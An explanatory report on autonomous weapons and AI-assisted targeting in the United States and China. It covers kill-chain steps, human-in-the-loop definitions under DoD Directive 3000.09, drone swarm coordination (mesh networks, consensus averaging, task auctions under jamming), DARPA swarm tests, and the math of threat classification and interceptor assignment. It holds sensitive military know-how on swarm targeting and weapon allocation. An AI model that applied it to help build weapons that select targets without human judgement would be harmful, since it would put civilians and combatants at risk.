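# Networked autonomous weapons and AI-assisted battlefield decisions in the United States and China

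## What counts as an autonomous weapon, and where do people decide?

The US military uses the term "autonomous weapon" for a weapon that can choose and attack its own targets once someone has switched it on. The United States and China are both building unmanned aircraft, boats and ground vehicles that coordinate with one another. Both are also building software that classifies detected objects, ranks targets and proposes attacks to commanders. Such software is a decision-support system, which recommends attacks but leaves the firing to a person or another system. Public debate often confuses this software with autonomous weapons. Sellers add to the confusion because, as Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (July 2026) notes, defence contractors will often describe their products in whatever terms win contracts.

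The easiest way to tell them apart is to follow one attack from beginning to end.

### The kill chain

The kill chain is the military term for the steps from finding a target to striking it and checking the result. The usual American list has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess. It grew out of an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then chief of staff of the US Air Force, who predicted that it would soon be possible to find, fix or track, and target anything moving on the Earth's surface. "Engage" and "assess" came later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000).

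Now suppose that a warship's radar picks up an aircraft nobody aboard can identify.

| Step | What happens aboard | What a person may decide |
|---|---|---|
| Find | The radar detects something in the air | Where to search, and whether the contact deserves attention |
| Fix | The crew pins down its position and works out what it is from its speed, height, radio emissions and reply to an electronic challenge | Whether to call it friendly, neutral, unknown or hostile |
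| Track | Sensors follow it and update its course | Whether to keep watching, warn it by radio or send a jet to look |
| Target | The crew matches a weapon to it and checks the rules for opening fire | Whether it is a lawful and sensible target, and with what to hit it |
| Engage | The ship launches a missile | Whether to fire, and whether to abort in flight if the missile allows it |
| Assess | The crew checks whether the aircraft fell | Whether to fire again |

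A mistake early in the chain affects the steps that follow. On the night of 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg, in the Red Sea, fired two missiles at two American fighter jets within about a minute. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), drawing on the Navy's investigation, reports that the first missile destroyed its target as or after the jet's crew ejected, the second missed, and the ship targeted a third friendly jet but did not fire. The ship's crew had mistaken the two jets for cruise missiles, according to Militarnyi. A new watch team had just come on duty, and The Washington Times (2025) reported that its members did not know the ship's friend-or-foe identification system was malfunctioning.

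The investigators called the shoot-down preventable. They traced it to miscommunication and oversights, with rushed training and failed equipment as underlying causes. Task & Purpose reports that they also cited "physiological and psychological factors" among the sailors on watch. People and equipment failed here, rather than a weapon acting on its own, which shows that a human decision isn't always a correct one. Software wouldn't necessarily have done better, because a program relying on the same broken identification system would have lacked the same information.

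The chain can also take longer than a ship's crew usually has. *It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) describes a strike on 7 April 2003, after someone supposedly spotted Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighbourhood at about 2 p.m. A B-1 bomber changed course for the target at 2:48, and by three o'clock the strike had left a large crater. Saddam survived, and American troops captured him that December.

### Four jobs a machine can take over

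A military can give a machine each of four jobs in the chain separately. The first is identifying threats, such as classifying a radar return as a "probable anti-ship missile". The second is recommending to the officer in charge that the ship shoot. The third is allocating weapons, which means working out which launcher, gun or jammer should deal with which threat, and this is hard when twenty threats are coming in at once. The fourth is firing the weapons.

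Machines have been able to do the whole sequence for decades in one narrow setting. Phalanx is a radar-guided gun that defends ships against missiles that have got past every other defence. According to the U.S. Navy's *MK 15* (2021), it searches for, detects, evaluates, tracks and engages targets by itself, then checks whether it has destroyed them, and the first one went to sea in 1980. The job suits a machine because it is limited to fast objects close to the ship, which leave almost no time for discussion.

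The more common arrangement today is to automate every step before the decision to fire. On the imaginary ship, software labels the contact a missile, recommends an attack, reserves an interceptor and prompts an officer, who presses a button to fire. The navy can truthfully report that a human made the decision, but the officer may have had only eight seconds and no information except what that software provided. Under those conditions, the officer consents to the attack but exercises very little judgement. Officers can exercise much more if they have two minutes and a second sensor, and are used to rejecting recommendations.

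Official statements rarely distinguish these situations. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report of June 2026, quotes an official of the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War) as saying that its AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". On the same day, the Pentagon announced that it would field a network of AI agents for battle management, decision support and targeting. The two statements are consistent if the agents identify, recommend and allocate while people approve. But whether the official's claim is true depends on what counts as AI, since Phalanx has been evaluating and engaging targets by itself for over forty years.

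### In, on and out of the loop

A common shorthand classifies weapon systems by the human's role. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement before it happens. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself unless a supervisor stops it. With a human out of the loop, no person approves the engagement or can stop it in time.

An override switch keeps a person on the loop only if the engagement lasts long enough for them to understand what is happening and intervene in time. Phalanx fires up to 4,500 rounds a minute, or 75 a second. If a supervisor takes three seconds to notice a mistake and react, the gun can fire about 225 rounds before it is stopped.

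The same weapon can also fall into different categories depending on how its owner uses it. Anduril, an American arms company, has marketed its Altius drones as having an "operator on the loop". Yet in a 2023 interview its chief executive said that an operator must make the final call on each target, which would put the person in the loop. Just Security, which reports both of the company's descriptions, concludes that the military's choice to let a machine act matters as much as the machine's ability to do so.

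The long-standing example of a weapon with nobody in the loop is Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s that detects, attacks and destroys enemy radars. Recent combat use is harder to establish. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as autonomous, and it can reportedly find, select and attack a target without an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, says in one passage that no one has fielded true end-to-end autonomy and that Russia has come closest, but in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. The V2U's autonomy is best treated as a wartime report rather than an established fact.

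The Pentagon expects to move along this scale. It revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish the text. According to Bloomberg, the doctrine describes current practice as human in the loop and anticipates "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", which would put humans on the loop. The doctrine adds that the speed of future warfare and adversaries' progress in AI "may require" completely autonomous systems. These forecasts of future requirements are not evidence that such systems exist.

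### Who selects the target

The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that lethal autonomous weapons have no internationally agreed definition. The US definitions are public and fairly precise, so they are useful for describing Chinese systems too, although they don't bind China.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines a weapon system as autonomous if, after someone has activated it, it can "select and engage targets" with no more input from an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon system, once activated, is meant to engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. The 2012 version used the term "human operator". Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the word "human" had been removed, but the new text defines an operator as a person, so the change does not allow a computer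 to be the operator.

In June 2026 the White House gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. That period ended in early September, but no new text appears to be public, so this report uses the 2023 definitions.

Under the directive, a weapon that can select and engage targets without further input is autonomous, even if a person on the loop can stop it. The Pentagon calls such a weapon operator-supervised. People often match semi-autonomous weapons to "in the loop" and autonomous ones to "out of the loop", but this is only roughly right because supervised weapons are autonomous too. Supervision can exempt certain defensive systems, such as those that protect a crewed ship against incoming missiles, from the senior approval that other autonomous weapons need.

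A semi-autonomous weapon may acquire, track and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank those already selected, choose when to fire and guide itself to the target. A person must still decide which target to attack. The classification therefore depends little on how sophisticated the weapon is. An advanced missile fired at a ship that an officer has chosen is semi-autonomous, while a crude one that attacks any radar it detects is not.

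It is hard to say how specific an officer's choice of target must be. The Pentagon accepts a particular formation of enemy tanks as a specific target group, but not a general class of target or a type, such as one model of tank. Just Security describes a case that falls between the two. A brigade sends a swarm of drones, which coordinate with one another instead of each having a pilot, against a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered to find cover, and the question is whether the swarm may hunt them down one by one.

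The mission looks semi-autonomous at launch because an officer has picked the tank formation. When the drones arrive, something has to work out which tanks in the area belong to that formation. The officer's choice arguably still holds if the drones or another sensor have tracked each vehicle continuously since the approval. But if the drones only search the area for anything that looks like that kind of tank, they are attacking a type of target, and the machine is selecting the targets. The directive does not settle this case. According to Just Security, such a search would arguably break the chain of human judgement, and it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original target would answer for an unlawful strike.

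Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding, while purely semi-autonomous ones don't. The definition of "autonomous" depends on what a weapon can do, but the definition of "semi-autonomous" depends on what its owner intends it to do. A homing missile that locks on to a target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if its crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in the seeker's view. If the crew fired the same missile carelessly into a crowded strait, it could hit a ship nobody had chosen.

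### Seconds and days

The decisions discussed so far are engagement decisions, which concern one target and allow seconds or minutes to deal with it. A war also involves theatre decisions, about which parts of the enemy's forces to attack, in what order and with what. A theatre is the whole region of a war under one senior commander. Theatre decisions take days and shape a campaign.

A version of the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* that predates the April revision describes roughly the following process. Staff study an enemy system, such as an air-defence network, and work out which parts are worth attacking. Intelligence agencies check the evidence behind each proposed target, and the staff check that attacking it would still be useful and would comply with the law of war. They keep a list of approved candidates, a list of restricted targets and a no-strike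 list. Then they rank the candidates, and the commander approves all or part of the ranking. Planners pair targets with aircraft and weapons and send out orders, working from guidance issued between 24 hours and 10 days before the attack.

The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* distinguishes deliberate targeting, which is planned in advance, from dynamic targeting, which covers targets found too late to be planned for. The 2003 Baghdad strike was dynamic, with an hour between sighting and impact.

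Machines can identify, recommend and allocate here too, but one approval covers a whole list of targets, and people may fire every weapon. If software ranks the targets using a flawed assumption about which buildings are command posts, for example, it can repeat the mistake throughout the list before any pilot takes off. A country could fight a campaign without autonomous weapons and still let software largely determine what it bombed.

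The definitions fit this level badly. Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover systems that are not weapon systems, and people usually read "weapon" as the thing that flies or explodes. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande of CSIS want the term to include software that selects targets and directs weapons at them. Maven, the Pentagon's main targeting software, may be a forerunner of such software. They reason soundly that if the test is who selects the target, it should not matter whether a drone or a server at headquarters does the selecting. But their proposed scope may be too wide. They would include any military software agent "whose actions can lead to a kill", which might cover a program that schedules fuel deliveries.

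### Why both countries want the help

The United States and the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, face much the same pressures to use AI and autonomous weapons. The PLA calls war fought with AI "intelligentized warfare". Satellites, radars and drones produce more data than any staff can look through. Crews are also a bottleneck. According to CSIS, flying one small strike drone in Ukraine typically takes three to six people. Speed matters most in defending ships, where a crew may have only a minute or two to respond after a missile skimming the waves comes over the horizon. Each country's progress in AI also pushes the other to hurry. Distance is another pressure in the western Pacific. Guam, which has large American bases, is some 2,700 kilometres from Taiwan. China would fight closer to home, but to keep American carriers away it has to find moving ships far out in the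 Philippine Sea. Radio links over such distances depend on satellites or relay aircraft, which an enemy will try to jam or destroy. A drone that loses its link can turn back, carry on against the target a person gave it, or look for another one itself.

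## How do unmanned vehicles share information and divide up tasks?

A group of drones has more options than a single drone when the radio link to base fails. If the drones can still reach one another, one can pass on what another missed or take over the work of one that crashes. To do this, they need roughly the same picture of their surroundings and a rule for deciding which drone does what. Roboticists have worked on both problems for decades, mostly for civilian jobs such as search and rescue or tracking wildfires. They publish their methods openly.

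### Who makes the plan

Under central control, one computer collects all the information and sends each vehicle its orders. *AERIS* (2026) describes a small indoor example in which a ground station turned plain-language instructions into formations, while each drone's controller only kept its flight stable. A central planner can in principle find the best plan for the whole group. But the calculation gets much harder as the group grows, and the planner is a single point of failure, as *CC-OPI* (2026) notes.

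A group can instead put the planner aboard a leader vehicle. This shortens the radio links, since the leader flies with the others, but an enemy can shoot the leader down.

Under fully distributed control, each vehicle decides its own part from what it senses and what its neighbours send. *Swarm Choreography Made Simple* (2026) defines decentralised coordination this way. No single vehicle is indispensable, but vehicles with different information can make plans that clash. Lott and Honary (2026), in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*, list conflicting claims to a task, duplicate work and poor routes among the results.

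| Arrangement | If a vehicle or computer fails | If a radio link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Central control | The planner reassigns a lost vehicle's work, but losing the planner stops all new planning | The cut-off vehicle gets no new orders and follows its old ones or goes home |
| Leader vehicle | Losing a follower matters little, but losing the leader stops planning until another vehicle takes over | Cut-off followers may stall, or appoint a second leader while the first is still flying |
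| Fully distributed | The remaining vehicles share out the lost one's work | The group may split in two, with each half planning as if the other were gone |

Real systems often mix these arrangements. How vehicles communicate and how they get their tasks are separate design choices. For example, Northrop Grumman, an American arms company, built a swarm whose vehicles could all pass messages to one another but took their tasks from a central computer.

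### Mesh networks

Northrop's engineers started with ordinary Wi-Fi, where every message goes through a fixed access point. In *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation*, Taranta, Goeckner and colleagues (2023) report that this worked badly in the concrete mock towns where they tested. The team had to survey each site and install equipment before a mission, and large dead zones still remained. A rival team that also used access points found that two drones side by side couldn't exchange messages unless both were connected to the access point, which raised the risk of collisions.

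Northrop switched to a mesh network, in which every vehicle's radio can also relay messages for others. If drone A can reach B, and B can reach C, then A can reach C through B. If B crashes, the network looks for another route. In one building-search test, software placed some ground robots as relays to get maps from inside the building to the rest of the swarm.

A mesh doesn't add radio capacity, though. All the vehicles share the same frequencies, and each relay of a message takes more airtime. The standard messaging software Northrop used broke down beyond a few tens of vehicles, because so many radios transmitted at once that messages collided and had to be resent. The engineers wrote a replacement that transmits a message once to a whole group of receivers instead of sending separate copies, often more than 200.

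### Agreeing on what is where

Each vehicle in Northrop's swarm repeatedly broadcast its position, heading, battery level and current job. When it recognised something on camera, it also broadcast what it had seen and where, and the other vehicles stored the report. These broadcasts give the group a rough shared picture, but two drones looking at the same truck will estimate slightly different positions for it, so the system also needs sensor fusion, which combines data from several sensors into one estimate.

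Consensus by averaging is one way to do this without a central computer. Each drone sends its estimate to its neighbours, meaning the drones in direct radio contact with it, and then replaces its own estimate with a weighted average of its own and theirs. *Security Protection in Cooperative Control of Multi-agent Systems* (2021) gives the update rule as

$$x_i(k+1) = a_{ii}x_i(k) + \sum_{j \in N_i} a_{ij}x_j(k)$$

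where $x_i(k)$ is drone $i$'s estimate after $k$ rounds, $N_i$ is the set of its neighbours, and $a_{ij}$ is the weight it puts on neighbour $j$'s estimate.

Suppose drones A, B and C fly in a line and each can communicate only with the drones next to it. A estimates that a truck is 90 metres along a road, B estimates 120 and C estimates 180. A and C each give a weight of two thirds to their own estimate and one third to B's, while B weights all three equally.

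| Round | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 90 | 120 | 180 |
| 1 | 100 | 130 | 160 |
| 2 | 110 | 130 | 150 |
| 3 | 117 | 130 | 143 |

The estimates approach 130, the average of the three starting values, even though A and C never contact each other directly. Each drone's weights must add up to one, and the weights that all the drones give to any one drone's estimate must also add up to one. Otherwise, the estimates may settle on a different number.

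Large groups can take a long time to agree. *On Distributed Averaging Algorithms and Quantization Effects* (2007) proves that, in networks with two-way links, the time to reach agreement grows at most with the square of the number of vehicles. Doubling the size of a swarm could therefore require four times as many rounds of communication, and a moving target may leave before the vehicles agree.

The drones can also agree on a wrong answer. If C has its own position wrong and places the truck 60 metres too far along, the whole group settles on an answer that is 20 metres off. An enemy might cause such an error deliberately. If B crashes, A and C lose contact and keep their different estimates. The method suits quantities such as positions and headings. It can't average "tank" with "bus", although drones could average the probabilities they assign to each. *Distributed Multi-objective Multidisciplinary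 Design Optimization Algorithms* (2012) lists formation control, flocking and task assignment among the method's uses.

### Auctions

Once the drones have a common picture, they can use an auction to divide the work. Each drone's software calculates the effort a task would require, for example in minutes of flying, and sends that number to the others as a bid. The drone with the lowest bid takes the task. *Restricted Airspace Protection using Multi-UAV Spatio-TemporalMulti-Task Allocation* (2020) explains that the drones can work out their bids independently and only need to communicate to settle conflicts between them.

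Here is an example with three drones and three areas to search. The numbers are minutes of flying needed to reach each area.

| | North | Centre | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Drone 2 | 5 | 9 | 12 |
| Drone 3 | 11 | 8 | 3 |

Each drone bids for its nearest area. Drones 1 and 2 both bid for North, and drone 1 wins with a bid of 4. Drone 3 gets South with a bid of 3. Drone 2 then bids for Centre and gets it with a bid of 9, because each drone may hold only one area in this round and the other two already have theirs.

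The drones fly 16 minutes in total. If drone 1 went to Centre and drone 2 to North, the total would be 14 minutes, and the last drone would arrive after 6 minutes instead of 9. A central planner could find this assignment by comparing all six possible ones. The auction missed it because drone 1's software considered only which area drone 1 could reach soonest.

Now suppose drone 2 crashes just after take-off. Its status messages stop, and after a set time the other drones cancel its claim to Centre. (Northrop's command software treated a vehicle as out of contact after seven seconds of silence.) Drones 1 and 3 already have work, so each bids the flying time that Centre would add to its route. Say Centre is 4 minutes from North and 5 from South. Drone 1 could visit Centre after North, which adds 4 minutes, or before it, which adds 6, so it bids 4. Drone 3 would add the least time by visiting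 Centre after South, so it bids 5. Drone 1 wins with the lower bid and flies to North and then Centre, which takes 8 minutes in all.

Nobody at base had to do anything. But if drone 1's bid never reaches drone 3, both will fly to Centre. If drone 2 has only lost its radio and is still flying, it will search Centre as well.

When there are many tasks, drones can use a bundle auction, in which each drone bids for several tasks at once and plans a route through them. In the version Lott and Honary tested, a drone that loses one task must also give up all the later ones on its route, because it calculated those bids assuming its route would include the lost task. One late message can therefore cause a lot of rebidding.

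Lott and Honary measured the effect of lost messages in simulation. Four robots had to divide ten targets among themselves before setting off, and they tested each method on 100 layouts. With perfect radio links, the bundle auction reached a complete plan and stuck to it in 98 cases. When half the messages were lost at random, it did so in only 9. Two other methods succeeded in all 100.

In one of those two methods, the robots send no bids. Each robot calculates the assignment for the entire team, and they all get the same answer because they run the same calculation on the same data. The method succeeded in a test where lost messages couldn't do any harm, because every robot had identical data at the start. In separate simulated missions, the robots had to learn from messages which targets their teammates had already visited. When communications were poor, the method averaged about 1.7 wasted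 repeat visits per mission.

In Northrop's auction, vehicles calculated bids from their distance, battery level and condition, and a central computer picked the winners. Taranta and colleagues say this made it clearer which vehicles would do what and reduced radio traffic. They also tested a decentralised auction built by another company, Heron Systems. It let vehicles that had lost contact with the command post take on tasks as long as they could reach other vehicles, an advantage over the central auction under jamming.

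### Why jamming moves decisions onto the vehicle

Limited bandwidth is a reason to process data on board even when nobody is jamming. A live video stream typically takes a few million bits per second, so twenty drones sending video can fill a shared radio channel. A drone that recognises a truck with its own software can instead report the truck, its position and a confidence score in perhaps a few hundred bits.

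Jamming adds radio noise until the receiver can't pick out the signal. Long links usually fail first, because in open air a signal's strength falls with the square of distance. With the same equipment, a transmission from a base 100 kilometres away arrives 10,000 times weaker than one from a drone 1 kilometre away. Directional antennas and relay aircraft reduce the difference, but a group of drones may still be able to communicate among themselves when no one at base can reach them. The drones must then make any decision the base used to make, or it won't get made.

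Designers choose which decisions to hand over to software. Software can steer, avoid collisions and divide up search areas without choosing what to attack. In Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's June 2025 attack on Russian airfields, operators picked the final target groups on their screens, and according to Just Security the drones could adjust their flight paths after losing the signal. Russia's V2U drone reportedly selects its target without any link to an operator.

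### Perdix, CODE and OFFSET

The Pentagon has tested these ideas in flight for about a decade. In October 2016, three fighter jets released 103 small Perdix drones over China Lake, California. The Department of Defense said the swarm had no leader and could adapt when drones joined or left. It listed "collective decision-making", formation flying and "self-healing" among the behaviours demonstrated, but its announcement did not include the number of operators or any figures on how well the drones performed. The test is good evidence that many small drones can survive ejection from a fast jet and fly together, but weaker evidence of how well they make decisions.

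DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, addressed the problem of lost links in its CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment). Before CODE, each drone needed at least one operator, and a drone that lost contact fell back on its last programmed mission. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes tests in Arizona in which a human commander gave aircraft their objectives, and testers then cut communications and satellite navigation for long periods. The aircraft still searched for and "engaged" both planned and unexpected targets without live human direction. They were stand-ins for strike aircraft, and the air defences they faced were simulated in software.

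DARPA (2019) said the real aircraft in the final demonstration, in February 2019, had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those meant to use the software eventually. CODE therefore showed that a few slow aircraft could divide up a mission without contact with base, but not that they could find real targets in a war.

OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), another DARPA programme, aimed to let small infantry units use up to 250 air and ground robots in cities. Earlier research had found that one person could direct only about eight to twelve robots individually. OFFSET's operators instead gave the swarm a task, such as scouting a building, and software chose the vehicles. The final experiment took place at Fort Campbell in November 2021. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reports the results of the second team, which Raytheon led.

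| Test | Real vehicles | Simulated vehicles | People in control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perdix, 2016 | 103 aircraft | None mentioned | Not stated |
| CODE, 2018 | Up to 6 aircraft | Up to 24 | A mission commander |
| CODE, 2019 | 6 aircraft | Up to 14 | A mission team; DARPA said one operator could command several aircraft |
| OFFSET, Northrop, 2021 | 84 aircraft and 90 ground vehicles | Not stated | One operator, plus a team |
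| OFFSET, Raytheon, 2021 | 130 drones | 30 | One operator |

The figure of one operator for 174 vehicles leaves out most of the people involved. Northrop's team also had a commander, an engineer monitoring the vehicles' condition, a field operations officer, eight or nine support staff and a network engineer from the radio supplier. Including the operator, there was roughly one person for every 13 vehicles. Some of them were there for test safety or to deal with short battery life, so a mature system might need fewer. But an army that used this test to plan for one soldier per swarm would be badly short of staff.

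The swarm also had an easier job than in combat. Most of the people, bombs and other objects it had to find were printed square markers, which a camera can read far more reliably than it can recognise a partly hidden gunman. Weapons effects were simulated over Bluetooth. Northrop never reached 250 vehicles in an official experiment and blamed logistics. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (Brown and Adams, 2023) describes getting 250 vehicles out of a small launch area as "a daunting challenge".

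### What published research can do in 2026

Recent academic flight tests are much smaller, often with three to a dozen drones. But each drone tends to do more, and may have to map its surroundings and plan its own path with an onboard computer.

In one outdoor flight test, *C²-Explorer* (2026) had three drones divide up the exploration of unfamiliar places as they flew. They covered a 40-by-31-metre patch of woodland in 69 seconds and a 48-by-20-metre building area in 52 seconds. Their top speed was 1 metre per second, slower than walking pace.

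Other researchers try to do without radio messages between drones. In *Perception-Aware Multi-UAV Implicit Coordination in the Wild*, Boldrer, Kamler and colleagues (2026) tested such a system in simulation and in field experiments. It is meant for places where satellite navigation isn't available, such as dense forest. Every drone follows the same rules and reacts to what it senses around it. Jamming can't cut communication between the drones because there is none, but this also means they can't hold an auction or warn each other about something only one of them has seen.

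*Communication-Free Collective Navigation for a Swarm of UAVs* (2026) reports indoor and outdoor flights by five real drones running software trained in simulation. The drones kept together and avoided obstacles without communicating. The paper claims "excellent generalization and robustness", but its results come from one trial per environment, far too few to estimate how often the drones would crash.

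Unmanned vehicles tend to perform worse outdoors than in simulation. *Distributed Stochastic Optimal Control for Pattern-Oriented Swarms* (2026) describes flights of twelve small drones indoors and then four larger ones outdoors, in a triangle and through a gate. The outdoor flight succeeded, but its measured performance was worse than in simulation, partly because the onboard computers could consider fewer possible manoeuvres in the time available.

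The most thorough flight testing in this group addresses a more basic problem, keeping drones from hitting each other. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) draws on 140 outdoor vehicle flights, including six swarm flights with eight drones each. The drones check in flight whether their paths could lead to a collision and take safe action if so. The researchers had to modify this method because it relied on assumptions that didn't match how the real drones behaved.

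## How does software turn sensor data into threat assessments and options?

Before a group of vehicles can divide up tasks, people or software must decide what the tasks are. That begins with threat assessment, or judging what a detected object is, what it can do, what its operators intend and how urgent the threat is. Software can then suggest a response. The process has seven steps, and image recognition matters mostly in the first two.

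| Step | What the software works out | Usual technique |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Whether a signal is an object or just noise | A threshold on signal strength, or image recognition |
| Classification | What kind of object it is | Image recognition, or comparison with a library of known signals |
| Track matching | Which reports from different sensors concern the same object | Statistics and optimisation |
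| Intent | What the people in charge of the object mean to do | Rules, probability models and human judgement |
| Ranking | Which threat is most urgent | Rules and scoring formulas |
| Pairing | Which weapon or unit should deal with which threat | Optimisation |
| Courses of action | A complete plan, with support and timing | Search, simulation and, more recently, language models |

### Finding and classifying objects

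A radar receives echoes from waves and rain as well as from ships. Its software reports an object only when an echo is stronger than the background by a set threshold. If engineers lower this threshold, the radar will pick up smaller boats but also report more waves as objects. A neural network can detect objects in photographs and video by marking areas that resemble objects in its training pictures.

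The same network often also classifies the objects. Developers train it on thousands of pictures that people have labelled "destroyer", "tanker" or "fishing boat", and it gives each new object a score for each label. The scores tend to be less reliable when an object looks unlike anything in the training pictures, perhaps because of snow, camouflage or an odd camera angle.

Even a good classifier can produce mostly false alerts if the objects it looks for are rare. Suppose software monitors 10,000 vessels, of which 100 are military. If the classifier detects 95% of the military vessels and wrongly flags 2% of the others, it raises 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones (2% of 9,900), so only about 32% of its alerts are correct.

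The general formula is

$$P(\text{military} \mid \text{alert}) = \frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f}$$

where $p$ is the share of objects that are military, $s$ is the share of military objects that the classifier catches, and $f$ is the share of other objects that it wrongly flags. Here $p$ is 0.01, $s$ is 0.95 and $f$ is 0.02.

The result depends heavily on $p$. If a manufacturer tested the same classifier on equal numbers of military and civilian vessels, about 98% of the alerts would be right. An accuracy figure from such a test is a poor guide to how the classifier would perform in a busy shipping lane.

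### What a second sensor adds

A second sensor can help, but the software first has to match each of its reports to the right object. Suppose a patrol aircraft's radar is tracking two ships, and a satellite photographed the same two ships three minutes ago. A ship sailing at 20 knots covers nearly two kilometres in that time, so the software estimates where each ship in the photograph should be now, rules out implausible matches, and picks the set of pairings with the smallest total mismatch. Assigning drones to search areas is the same kind of problem.

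If the ships are close together, the software may swap them and put the label "warship" on a fishing boat's track. Later updates can leave the label there. Averaging the two sensors' position estimates doesn't help, because the estimates are for different ships.

Suppose the matching works and the second sensor is as accurate as the first. The software raises an alert only if both sensors flag a vessel. If their errors are independent, the second sensor confirms about 90 of the 95 correct alerts (95%) and repeats about 4 of the 198 false ones (2%), so about 96% of the remaining alerts are correct. But if both sensors make exactly the same errors, the second removes no false alerts, and the share of correct alerts stays at 32%.

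| Arrangement | Military vessels flagged | Other vessels flagged | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Two sensors must agree, independent errors | 90 | 4 | 96% |
| Two sensors must agree, identical errors | 95 | 198 | 32% |
| Either sensor is enough, independent errors | Nearly 100 | 392 | 20% |

When two sensors with independent errors must agree, they miss about ten military vessels, compared with five for a single sensor. A navy that fears missing a warship more than it fears false alarms might accept an alert from either sensor and hire more people to check the alerts.

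Real pairs of sensors usually fall between the two extremes. If the second sensor repeated a quarter of the first one's false alerts, about 50 false alerts would remain and about 65% of alerts would be right. A radar and a camera tend to fail for different reasons, since fog that blinds a camera hardly affects most radars. But two cameras whose software was trained on the same pictures are likely to mistake the same trawler for a patrol boat. A convincing decoy can fool both a camera and a radar. A single report can also reach headquarters by two routes, and software that doesn't recognise the duplicate will count it as confirmation.

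Separate accuracy figures for two sensors don't show how often both are wrong about the same object. A military needs to test the sensors together and count those shared errors.

### Why intent is harder

A vessel either is or isn't a destroyer, and someone can usually fly over and check. Its captain's intentions are much harder to check. The captain may be waiting for orders and not yet know whether the ship will attack.

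Developers also have very little data on real attacks from which a program could learn. Chinese military aircraft have flown near Taiwan thousands of times in recent years without attacking it. A program trained on those flights would have examples of patrols and exercises but none of the start of an invasion. It could predict "no attack" every time and be right about every flight in its records. Developers can add simulated attacks, but these only reflect how the developers expect an enemy to behave.

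An enemy will also try to deceive the software. A destroyer is difficult to disguise as a tanker because its size and shape are hard to change, but an enemy may be able to make an attack look like an exercise just by holding many similar exercises first. The enemy can also use those exercises to learn which manoeuvres set off an alarm.

Software has to infer intent from signs it can detect, such as speed, heading, height, radio emissions and whether the crew answers a call. An aircraft that has its targeting radar on and flies straight at a ship may be attacking, threatening or practising. A program could give each possibility a probability, but little evidence would support the numbers. On a commander's screen, "80% hostile" looks as reliable as "80% tank", although developers can test the second figure against thousands of real tanks.

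### Ranking threats and assigning weapons

The simplest measure of urgency is how soon a threat could do harm. A missile 20 kilometres away that flies at 300 metres a second arrives in 67 seconds. An aircraft 60 kilometres away at 250 metres a second takes four minutes. Software can rank threats by this time, then adjust the ranking for what each threat could hit and how much damage it could do.

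Air-defence engineers often treat ranking threats and assigning weapons as a single problem. *A Novel Two-Staged Decision Support based Threat Evaluation and Weapon Assignment Algorithm* (Naeem, Masood and colleagues, 2009) puts this problem at the core of a country's system for watching and controlling its airspace. In a related paper, *A Novel Two-Stage Dynamic Decision Support based Optimal Threat Evaluation* (2009), the software relies on one library of threat types, such as fighters and helicopters, and another of weapons. For each weapon-target pair, it looks up the chance of a kill and an index of lethality.

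Consider a small case with three interceptors, each with a 70% chance of destroying whatever it is fired at. A missile is heading for an aircraft carrier, and a drone is heading for a supply ship. The commander's staff have given the carrier a value of 10 and the supply ship a value of 3. The software looks for the assignment with the lowest expected loss,

$$\sum_i V_i (1-q)^{n_i}$$

where $V_i$ is the value of the ship that threat $i$ endangers, $q$ is the chance that one interceptor succeeds, and $n_i$ is the number of interceptors fired at that threat.

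| Interceptors at the missile | Interceptors at the drone | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3.27 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2 | 3.27 |
| 0 | 3 | 10.08 |

The best choice is to send two interceptors at the missile and one at the drone. If an earlier step labels the drone a probable decoy, the software cuts the value at stake from 3 to 0.5, and the best choice becomes firing all three at the missile and letting the drone through. The optimisation is correct in both cases, so if the drone is real, the error is in the classification, and checking the arithmetic won't reveal it.

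With dozens of weapons and threats, there are too many combinations to list, so programs use shortcuts. The system with the two libraries adapts a method for the "stable marriage" problem, which looks for pairings in which no weapon and threat would match each other better than they match their assigned counterparts. This step doesn't require modern AI, and engineers were publishing such methods long before language models could write a plan.

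### From a pairing to a plan

A course of action is one complete option for what a force should do. Pairing might assign a bomber to attack a radar. The course of action adds the tanker that refuels the bomber, the aircraft that jams enemy radars, the route and the timing. A US Air Force solicitation on BidNet Direct describes the result as a "web of events" that leaves every participant in some position after the attack.

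Software can generate such plans by search. It starts with a few plans, makes thousands of variations and estimates how each would turn out, for example from field-manual tables of force ratios and rates of advance. It keeps the best ones and varies them again. The method is fast and easy to audit, but it can only combine actions that programmers have put into it.

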